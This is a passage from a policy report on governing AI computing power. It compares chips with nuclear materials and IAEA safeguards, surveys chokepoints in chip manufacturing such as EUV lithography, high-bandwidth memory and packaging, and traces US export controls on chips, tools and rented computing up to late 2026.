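Sastry and colleagues compare computing power with uranium in an appendix and find the analogy encouraging but inexact. Their most useful correction is that a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Data corresponds to the uranium fed into the plant, and the trained model to the enriched product. Equating chips with enriched uranium, as some slogans do, confuses the machine with its product. Inspectors can weigh the uranium a plant has enriched, but a count of chips shows only the most that their owner could have made.

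Counting centrifuges is still useful because enrichment capacity largely determines a state's "breakout time", the minimum time it needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Nonproliferation policy has focused on enrichment capacity for that reason. The number and speed of a state's chips similarly determine how long a given training run would take. Chips are easier to track in one respect, because their supply chain is more concentrated.

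A more serious difference is that chips don't emit telltale radiation. A detector at a port can pick up uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can work out a sample's exact composition from its radiation. Traces of material can also show what a plant has been doing. A chip in a suitcase looks like any other electronics, and training a model leaves no residue in the server room. Chip inspectors would have to rely far more on serial numbers, records and hardware tests, and a cheat can falsify the serial numbers and records.

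Civilian use does not in itself prevent tracking, because the IAEA spends most of its time on civilian material. But uranium's enrichment level gives some indication of its purpose. The 2015 agreement with Iran allowed enrichment to 3.67 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90 per cent, so a stock at 60 per cent is alarming even without other evidence of its intended use. A chip's speed rating does not indicate its purpose in the same way, because the same H100 can run a customer-service assistant and train a weapons model on the same day.

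Nuclear history also has no real parallel to a leaked model. Anyone who downloads one avoids the expense of training it, and even a perfect record of every chip in the world would not show that the model had been copied. Sastry and colleagues conclude that developers need strong security and that governments should set up controls before capable models are widely available.

The system for tracking nuclear material grew over decades in response to crises, and Sastry and colleagues, following earlier research, describe the result as a patchwork. The early IAEA mostly checked the sites that states had declared. After undeclared nuclear work turned up in some states with full safeguards agreements, the agency began seeking wider powers in 1993, which led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it give the agency more information and access, so that it can judge whether their declarations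 are complete as well as correct. Almost thirty years later, the IAEA has concluded for only 75 states that all their nuclear material is in peaceful use, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda Item 5c* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. A chip register would have the same limitation, since inspectors could account for every chip at declared data centres and still miss an undeclared one.

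The nuclear system also places the fewest requirements on the United States and China, the countries that matter most for AI. Both are recognised nuclear-weapon states, with voluntary agreements under which the IAEA selects facilities from a list that the state draws up. No inspectorate has ever kept full accounts of either country's nuclear material. A limit on AI chips that bound both countries would require them to accept more than they do for plutonium.

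### North Korea and Iran

Sastry and colleagues partly credit nuclear controls for the fact that few states have acquired the bomb since 1945 and no terrorist has used one. The controls' contribution is hard to measure because alliances, cost and fear of retaliation also held states back. The controls' failures are better documented, and in the best-known case the accounting itself worked.

North Korea sent the IAEA its first declaration in May 1992. Inspectors soon found that the declared plutonium and waste did not match their own analysis, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it admitted. According to an account on a United Nations site, American satellite images showed two undeclared buildings of the kind that usually store nuclear waste, which the North Koreans had tried to disguise by planting trees. The IAEA asked to see the buildings, and North Korea refused. The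 IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* reports that the agency's board found the country in breach in April 1993 and referred it to the Security Council, which called on it to comply, and that a year later North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the fuel's history.

A deal with the United States then froze the main plants for eight years, with inspectors continuously present. The deal collapsed after the United States said in October 2002 that North Korea had admitted to a uranium enrichment programme. That December, North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and reported a nuclear test in October 2006.

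The inspectors raised the alarm within a year, and governments had fourteen years between the first mismatch and the test, but they had no effective response that they were willing to use. A chip regime would face the same problem with much less time. The test came nearly four years after the inspectors were expelled, whereas an owner who expelled chip inspectors might need only a few months to finish a training run.

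In Iran, seals and cameras preserved inspectors' knowledge between visits only for as long as the government let the visits continue. Inspectors lost access to the main sites after American and Israeli strikes in June 2025, and they still cannot say where Iran's most enriched uranium is, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). When they last knew the size of the stock, it was 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. That amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) reported.

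Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack. Whether or not Iran is right, military action followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026. Governments will remember this if asked to declare their largest data centres. An honest declaration would reveal where those data centres are, and Hendrycks and colleagues already expect rival powers to sabotage each other's AI projects.

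## Where are the chokepoints in chip manufacturing, and how long will they last?

The case for tracking chips at the factory depends on chokepoints, steps with so few suppliers that a government with authority over them can decide who gets the product. Some are already weakening. China, for example, is starting to make its own high-bandwidth memory, though badly. The chokepoint in EUV lithography looks much more durable, and the more careful forecasts put commercial use of Chinese EUV machines no earlier than the late 2030s.

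### How EUV machines make and focus light

The finest detail a lithography machine can print depends on the light and the optics, in a relation known as the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k depends on the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV, use light of 193 nanometres to print their smallest features, and the best of them have an aperture of 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so a standard EUV machine can print features about 3.5 times smaller, despite its lower aperture of 0.33. ASML's latest model raises the aperture to 0.55.

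Producing this light takes a complex machine of its own. A generator fires droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber at 70 metres per second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that it gives off EUV light. ASML's machines repeat this 50,000 times a second. ZEISS's *The light behind the digital age* puts the plasma at about 220,000°C, nearly 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun.

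Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the whole light path has to be in a vacuum, with mirrors in place of lenses. Each mirror has up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, whose reflections reinforce one another. A mirror still reflects at most 70 per cent of the light, so less than 3 per cent is left after ten reflections, which is why the source has to be so powerful. The surfaces must also be almost perfectly smooth. ASML estimates that if a mirror were enlarged to the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high.

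The German firm Zeiss, which makes all the optics for ASML's EUV machines, held its first EUV workshop in 1995 and delivered its first production optics in 2012. Phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2018. A newcomer would have to replace a supply chain that extends far beyond these two companies. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* counts 5,100 suppliers to ASML and more than 100,000 components in each EUV machine. A rival can't simply buy the hardest parts, because ASML owns 24.9 per cent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors, bought the light-source maker Cymer in 2013, and forbids its core suppliers by contract to sell EUV components to anyone else.

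### Printing fine lines with older machines

Without EUV, a chipmaker can still use immersion DUV machines, which project light through a layer of water to sharpen the image. ASML also dominates this market, with a 98.7 per cent share in 2024, and Nikon had the rest. AI Futures Project reports that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, before successive restrictions cut off many of the advanced models.

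By the Rayleigh criterion, an immersion machine can print parallel lines in one exposure only if they are at least about 71 nanometres apart, measured from the start of one line to the start of the next. To print finer patterns, the fab divides the pattern among several masks, the plates that carry the image. It prints and etches one set of lines, then prints another set in the gaps. A different method grows a thin film on both sides of each printed line and then removes the line, leaving two narrower lines in its place. Repeating the process makes four. Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning* calls this method cost-effective, but the method requires many deposition and etching tools, which the company sells.

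Every extra pass takes machine time. If the pass is a separate exposure, the fab must also pay for another mask and align it with the pattern already on the wafer. An alignment error of a few nanometres can ruin the circuit. Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning Advancements For EUV* lists such errors among the reasons that single exposures give higher yields.

SMIC, China's largest foundry, has taken the method further than many people expected. Its newest process, N+3, makes the Kirin 9030 processor in Huawei's phones. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports that the tightest wires measured 32.5 nanometres apart. That is less than half the 71-nanometre limit for a single exposure, so two interleaved exposures would not be enough. The spacing is also tighter than the 36 nanometres on Intel's newest processors,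 although the article warns that this measure is cherry-picked. In overall density, N+3 only matches TSMC's N6, a late version of its 7-nanometre process. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre chips.

A process that works for phones may still be a poor one for AI. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), from a firm that takes chips apart, predicts low yields on N+3 for data-centre chips because they are much larger. If flaws fall at random, the effect of size is easy to work out:

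yield of a large die = (yield of a small die)^(large area ÷ small area)

If 80 per cent of one-square-centimetre phone dies work, about 17 per cent (0.8^8) of eight-square-centimetre AI dies would work. SMIC could make the AI chips, but most of the dies would be faulty.

The machines behind this progress are mostly Dutch. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to DUV machines that Chinese companies bought from ASML and stockpiled before the restrictions. The machines need spare parts and skilled servicing for as long as they run, so China's dependence continues after the sale. Chinese fabs have been preparing for a cut-off by using outside engineers and grey-market parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

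### Leading-edge fabrication

A company needs more than the best lithography machines to match TSMC. Samsung also has EUV machines, yet The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) puts its share of world foundry revenue at 5.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, close to SMIC's 5.4 per cent. *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (Chang and Huang, 2026) reported that TSMC's share rose from 64.4 per cent in 2024 to 69.9 per cent in 2025. These figures include both old and new processes, so they understate TSMC's share of the most advanced chips.

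Advanced chips are hard to make because hundreds of delicate steps must work together consistently on every wafer. Engineers learn which small changes raise the yield mostly by running a process at full volume, and TSMC has the most volume. Switching to another foundry is also expensive for its customers. A design for one foundry's process does not carry over to another's, so a chip designer must redo much of the layout, pay for new masks and accept a period of uncertain yields. TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines are full of orders for AI servers, so it has little need to win over customers. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, found the company increasingly open about this bargaining power.

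Intel, which makes its own processors in the United States, is the other serious candidate. But an AI chip designer needs a foundry that can deliver very large dies in high volume, and shipping laptop processors isn't evidence that Intel can do so.

### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory is fast because it moves data over many lines at once. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data lines, each carrying up to 9.6 billion bits a second, for a total of about 1.2 terabytes a second. To fit that many connections into a small space, the manufacturer stacks 8 or 12 memory dies and runs copper through holes in the silicon. The dies have to be thin and the joints tiny, and heat has to escape from the middle of the stack.

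Small failure rates at each layer compound when memory chips are stacked. If each of 12 layers succeeds 97 per cent of the time, 69 per cent of stacks will work, but at 89 per cent a layer, only a quarter will. Reported yields at real manufacturers differ by about this much. *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from late October 2026 carried by The Standard, cites people familiar with the matter who put yields at about 70 per cent for SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, and 20 to 30 per cent for CXMT, the main Chinese contender.

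SK Hynix earned 50 per cent of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and the American company Micron 18 per cent (the figures are rounded). CXMT is already the fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory, with 10 per cent of that market. It has sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production by the end of the year. In tests, though, the samples performed more like the previous generation, and the leading makers have moved on to HBM4.

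At CXMT's yields, each good stack takes 2 to 3.5 times as much production as it would at SK Hynix. A commercial firm might wait, but CXMT is going ahead because Chinese AI chipmakers are so short of memory that they pay several times the normal price through unofficial channels. Huawei and three other Chinese designers have raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs rose. The chokepoint is therefore starting to make Chinese AI chips more expensive rather than block their production. It still limits how many chips China can make, but each improvement in CXMT's yield will loosen that limit. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that mass production could begin in 2027, and points out that many Chinese designs can do useful work without HBM4.

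TSMC's version of advanced packaging, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), sets the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin base that carries thousands of fine wires between them. This step comes late in production, so one bad joint can waste a set of expensive working parts. Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative at comparable scale or yield.

Even so, packaging is probably an easier chokepoint to get around than the fab. Its wiring is far coarser than a processor's, so a Chinese company can attempt it without an EUV machine. SMEE, the older of China's two main lithography firms, found most of its buyers in packaging. TSMC's advantage is chiefly that it has built the capacity and learned to run it, and competitors with enough money can do the same.

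### Other tools, chemicals and software

The largest makers of chipmaking tools after ASML are Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Naura, a Chinese company, came fifth in sales in 2025, ahead of the American measurement specialist KLA.

China has made more progress in etching, deposition and measurement tools than in lithography. According to Chinese industry association figures quoted by Tom's Hardware, domestic suppliers won 35 per cent of Chinese fabs' equipment spending in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. Their share was above 40 per cent in etching and deposition, 25 per cent in measurement and 18 per cent in lithography, where most of the machines were for packaging or old processes. Since the end of 2025, fabs adding capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. This guarantees Chinese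 toolmakers customers, whatever the quality of their tools, and gives them the production experience they lack. But in March 2026 several of the industry's own leaders described it as "small, fragmented, and weak".

Chemicals get less attention than machines but may remain a chokepoint for longer. AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese producers supply less than 1 per cent of China's photoresist for DUV machines. Photoresist is the light-sensitive film on the wafer. Chinese producers have barely begun research on the kind used in EUV machines. Even if China built its own EUV machines, it would still be vulnerable to an embargo if they ran on Japanese photoresist.

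Design software is another chokepoint. The most advanced AI chips have more than 300 billion transistors, and engineers can arrange and check them only with programs that model how a particular fab's process behaves. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate this market. A customer cut off today can keep using the version it has, but that version won't match the fab's next process. Chinese software firms can tune their own programs to SMIC's processes, so this chokepoint mainly threatens Chinese designers who want to use TSMC.

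### China's lithography programme

ASML's market value fell by about $44 billion in July 2026 on news that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools*, a Straits Times article based on Reuters reporting, identifies the manufacturer as Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the roughly 130 that ASML delivers each year.

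China's domestically made DUV lithography machines can reportedly print 28-nanometre features in one exposure and reach 7 nanometres with several. Nobody outside the programme has seen figures for their speed or alignment, and the first units are for testing in fabs. Many critical components come from Japan, and late deliveries have held down production. UDN's *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色*, a Taiwanese account of Financial Times reporting, says the projection lens in an earlier model reportedly came from Zeiss, perhaps through the second-hand market. It also says two Chinese memory makers have enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, which gives them time to test domestic machines without relying on them for production.

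China's EUV work is at a much earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that filled nearly a whole factory floor. Former ASML engineers helped build it, partly with parts from old ASML machines. It generated EUV light but had made no working chips, and its optics were several steps behind Zeiss's, according to Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

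News since then has mostly concerned light sources. By August 2026 a group in Harbin had reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 for ASML's production machines. That autumn the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a source of just over 15 watts, without switching it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the company seems to measure power at the plasma, before the losses in the mirrors, whereas ASML measures it further along. In November another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million to develop a prototype that its chief executive considers good enough to inspect chips and test photoresists (iXBT's *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026)). None of this is close to a machine a fab could use, but several Chinese teams are now trying different designs, so the programme no longer depends on one laboratory.

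ASML's history is a rough guide to how long the rest could take, and AI Futures Project uses it in two ways. One is to take the number of years the industry needed to go from starting work on a technology to making chips with it in commercial volume, and add that to the date when China started. The other is to find the old ASML machine most like China's present one and count forward from there. For example, the Shenzhen prototype resembles ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. TSMC began commercial 5-nanometre production with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, so a Chinese equivalent would arrive between 2037 and 2039.

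| Chinese machines in large-scale commercial use | Counting from when China's effort began | Counting from China's present machine |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, able to make 7 nm chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV, able to make 5 nm chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

All four ranges are based on the experience of one company, ASML, which had to discover what worked. It tried xenon as the source of its plasma before changing to tin, and China can skip that step. China can also hire ASML's former staff, steal documents and take apart the machines it owns, and its government will pay for components long before there is a market for them. AI systems might speed up the engineering too, but how much is one of the forecast's largest unknowns. But ASML had world-class suppliers from the start and worked closely with TSMC, Intel and Samsung. Chinese suppliers have less experience, and Chinese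 fabs avoid domestic lithography machines whenever they can get one from ASML.

Analysts at the bank UBS also expect no viable Chinese EUV machine within a decade, but they expect volume production of immersion DUV machines in two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. Much of the difference from the table may come from definitions, since a factory can produce DUV machines in quantity well before chipmakers can use them to make 7-nanometre chips at a good yield.

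Commercial use may also be the wrong test for a security question. A company needs machines that run reliably enough to make money, whereas a government that wanted chips for its own AI programme could accept slow machines and very low yields. Chinese EUV could therefore matter in small quantities some years before the forecast dates for commercial use. Supplying data centres on the American scale, however, would take a great many of these poor machines.

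Huawei is trying to reduce its reliance on lithography. One of its executives, Richard Yu, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date. He also described a design method, Logic Folding, that shortens signal paths and packs transistors closer together. iXBT's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that Huawei hopes to use this method to reach the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. This is a company target, five years away, and N+3 is still at the density of N6.

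### If Taiwan's fabs stopped

The most valuable chokepoint is TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, an island China claims as its own. A blockade could close the fabs without damaging them, because they need imported fuel, chemicals and spare parts. The world would then lose most of its supply of new AI chips, and the United States would have few left to ration.

By a rough calculation, losing TSMC would raise SMIC's share of foundry revenue from 5.4 per cent to about a fifth, because all the foundries other than TSMC earn only 27.5 per cent of today's total. This slightly overstates the change, since TSMC also has fabs outside Taiwan. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so the United States would keep its lead at first. But its stock of chips would hardly grow, while China's own fabs might continue to add to China's. That is uncertain, because those fabs also rely on foreign parts and servicing,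 which would probably stop in a war.

New fabs outside Taiwan reduce the danger slowly. TSMC has made 4-nanometre chips in Arizona since late 2024, and Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer made there in October 2025, but at the time the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC also starts each new process in Taiwan, close to its research engineers, so its overseas fabs tend to be a generation or more behind. Memory is only partly safer, since SK Hynix and Samsung are in South Korea and Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

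Moving production would make the supply more secure but widen the chokepoint a little, since inspectors would have more sites to cover. That drawback is small because one company would run most of the sites. The controls may add to the risk, because the fewer Taiwanese chips China can buy, the less it loses if the fabs close.

### China's own chokepoints

China has similar power over several raw materials. In 2024 it produced 99 per cent of the world's gallium, according to US government figures cited in Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). It also mined 60 per cent and refined 91 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets, according to International Energy Agency data in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

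AI processors are made mostly of silicon, so gallium, germanium and strong magnets matter more for other components and factory equipment than for the processors themselves. Gallium is used in power electronics and radio components, and germanium in infrared optics and optical fibre. Strong magnets drive the motors in factory machinery, including the stages that position wafers under a lithography machine's lens.

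China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024 it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which was widely seen as retaliation for new American limits on chip technology. It added controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, during the tariff dispute. In October 2025 it announced a much wider rule covering any technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value (Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025)). President Trump responded by threatening a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on sales of critical software.

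After Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October 2025, China suspended the new rule and the mineral ban for about a year. The United States reportedly agreed to delay its "Affiliates Rule", which would have extended export restrictions to foreign companies half-owned by blacklisted ones. *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025), from the American law firm Clark Hill, treats the suspensions as tactical and predicts that China will keep its hold on these materials. If so, China's mineral controls won a concession on American export controls, and a tracking scheme that depends on such export controls will probably face the same pressure.

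Chinese leverage should fade sooner than Dutch leverage. Refining gallium is an old technology, and the main obstacles to doing it outside China are money and the few years it takes to restart or build plants. Until those plants are running, Beijing can tighten supply at short notice. In November 2026 it extended both suspensions by only two months, to 10 January 2027 for the rare earth rule and 27 January for the mineral ban. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported that exporters still need licences and that sales to the American military remain forbidden.

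## What do export controls cover, from factory tools to rented computing?

American export controls on AI hardware began in October 2022 with chips and the machines that make them. They now also cover the memory inside AI chips, the work foundries do for other companies, and computing time that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made most of these additions after buyers or sellers found a way around an earlier rule. It has also dropped or softened several rules under pressure from industry, allies and the Chinese government.

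### Foreign goods made with American technology

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Many reach their buyers without entering the United States, but the US government still claims authority over them. The Export Administration Regulations apply to goods in the United States, to American goods anywhere, and to foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 25 per cent. The foreign direct product rule also covers some foreign goods with no American parts, if the maker used American technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment derives from either.

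Almost every advanced fab uses American tools, and almost every chip designer uses American design software, so the rule reaches nearly all advanced chips. A company whose engineers are in Israel and whose chips are made in Taiwan may need US permission to sell a chip to a Malaysian buyer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, notes that the version of the rule for advanced computing chips still applies regardless of destination.

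Foreign companies have reason to comply because BIS can fine them or put them on its Entity List, a blacklist that cuts companies off from goods under American control. BIS's *News and Updates* reports that Bosch, the German engineering company, agreed in June 2026 to pay a $36 million penalty for sending Huawei about $72 million worth of sensors and automotive software over four years. Bosch had reported the shipments itself, and all the products were produced outside the United States.

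### Measuring a chip

The rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Its 8-bit speed gives almost the same TPP, and when the results differ, the highest one counts.

The rules also use a second measure, performance density:

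performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The area includes only logic dies with the three-dimensional transistors used in advanced processes, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with older processes. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 19.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set these thresholds for data-centre chips:

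| Level of control | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lighter | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Sellers need a licence to export chips at the stricter level to China. For chips at the lighter level, they can notify BIS in advance and ship if BIS does not object. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* calls this a "grey zone".

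The density test stops buyers from getting around the TPP limit by using many small chips. Without the test, a data centre could install eight chips with a TPP of 2,000 each in place of one H100. Each chip is far below the TPP limit of 4,800, but if its die measures only 300 square millimetres, its density is 6.7 and it needs a licence.

Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for China, to fall just below these thresholds. Its TPP is 2,368, and its density of 2.9 is below 3.2. But neither formula includes memory. The H20's memory is faster than the original H100's, which makes the chip much better at inference than one would expect from its TPP.

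### Why the chip rules changed in 2023 and 2024

The October 2022 rules aimed to slow China's military modernisation. They restricted a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800, which computed just as fast but was legal to sell to China because it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later made a similar version of the H100, which was also legal to sell there.

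In October 2023 BIS replaced the data-exchange test with one based on performance density, which brought the A800 and its successor under control. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries to stop companies there from passing chips on to China. The requirement now also covered companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could no longer buy chips that its parent was barred from buying.

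Huawei could have SMIC make its processors, but it still depended on foreign suppliers for high-bandwidth memory. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) therefore extended the controls to separate memory stacks that move more than 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre of their area. An HBM3E stack moves about 1,200 gigabytes a second from an area of little more than a square centimetre, so it exceeds the limit several times over. The foreign direct product rule lets Washington apply this limit to memory from SK Hynix and Samsung.

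### Tools for Chinese fabs

Exporters need a licence to supply some chipmaking tools to any buyer in China. For many other goods, whether they need one depends on what the buyer's fab makes. BIS restricts supplies to Chinese fabs that produce "advanced-node" chips, a category it redefined in December 2024. According to Holland & Knight (2024), an American law firm, the category includes processors with three-dimensional transistors or from a node of 16/14 nanometres or less, and storage chips with at least 128 layers. For ordinary memory, one test is whether the cell is smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres.

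Toolmakers therefore have to find out what their Chinese customers produce, but they have less access than an inspector would. A fab that makes older chips when it orders a machine can also change its process later.

Until 2025 a few foreign chipmakers could bring most American tools into their fabs in China without individual licences. BIS ended that privilege in August 2025 and said it intended to grant licences for running their existing fabs, but not for expanding capacity or upgrading technology.

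Enforcing the tool rules can take years. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, the second-largest penalty in BIS's history, for exports it made in 2021 and 2022. It had shipped ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties, to South Korea for assembly and then to a blacklisted company in China without a licence. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the machines' value of about $126 million.

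American controls on tools would achieve much less without the Netherlands and Japan, which also have important toolmakers. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell an EUV machine to China. Since September 2023 ASML has also needed Dutch licences for its better immersion DUV machines, and a year later the Dutch added two older models that Washington had been restricting on its own. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. Mondaq interprets parts of the American rules of October 2023 as an attempt to match Dutch and Japanese restrictions.

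Dutch and Japanese rules mostly list particular machines, while American rules also restrict ordinary equipment for certain fabs and bar Americans from helping those fabs. In December 2024 BIS claimed authority over more foreign tools made with American technology, but it exempted several allies with their own controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. A Japanese company can therefore sometimes supply a Chinese fab when its American competitor cannot.

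The Affiliates Rule, which covers companies half-owned by blacklisted ones, is still suspended. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, the day China's pause on its broadest rare earth rule also ends. For now, a blacklisted company can use a subsidiary that is not itself blacklisted, although sellers still have to watch for signs of diversion.

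### From a worldwide licence to sales in China

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control where the world's largest AI data centres would be built. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, required licences for advanced chips worldwide and put countries in three tiers. Eighteen close partners had the easiest access, most other countries faced limits on how many chips they could import, and arms-embargoed countries such as China had the least access. The rule also covered the unpublished parameters of the most advanced AI models.

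The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to let American AI spread without letting countries outside the inner circle become bases for Chinese developers. Companies and foreign governments protested, and in May 2025, just before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The older controls stayed in force. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American rules, because the chips might have been made unlawfully with American technology. The warning also applied outside China.

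Policy on sales to China changed just as quickly. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence. By August it had agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. On 8 December President Trump said approved customers in China could buy the much more powerful H200.

BIS put that decision into effect in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies because it has about the same TPP as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips are too powerful to qualify. The new test limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP, which addresses the weakness that the H20 exposed.

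Applicants have to show that the sale won't reduce the production capacity available to American customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips. The total TPP of a product shipped to China cannot exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers. To apply that cap, BIS needs figures on domestic sales as well as exports, which brings it a little closer to keeping an inventory.

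The administration also announced a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced AI chips, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. Chips from Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China, so the tariff gives the government a share of the sale. The administration defended the policy on strategic grounds. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

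Export licences are a limited record of chip sales because they show approvals rather than deliveries. Data released by the House of Representatives show that officials approved exports of nearly 900,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026. Fewer may have been delivered, because a licence does not oblige the buyer to go ahead, and the buyer's own government may object.

The administration loosened the rules further for the United Arab Emirates. In July 2026 BIS moved the country into a group of close partners and allowed its government and selected companies to receive AI chips without licences. BIS cited the Emirates' military partnership with the United States and their promise to make matching investments in American data centres.

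### Renting what a company cannot buy

A company can use a chip without owning it by renting computing time. After the 2023 rules, data centres in Southeast Asia bought large numbers of American chips and rented out time on them to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of the most advanced chips. Some of those chips may then have been smuggled to China, but their owners had less reason to risk that while they could apparently rent them out legally.

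BIS had encouraged that reading by stating in its earlier cloud computing guidance that a provider of computing capacity was not exporting anything to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new rule a significant exception to that guidance.

The rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came out on 16 November and took effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an arms embargo. The test is where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

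"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The limit is usually rounded to 750 H100s. A site would reach it with 300 or fewer of Nvidia's GB300s, or about four 72-chip racks. That is tiny by the standards of frontier training. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 750 H100s would need more than 50 years to complete a training run of 10^27 operations. But they could run many copies of a finished model, and the rule is meant to restrict both training and use.

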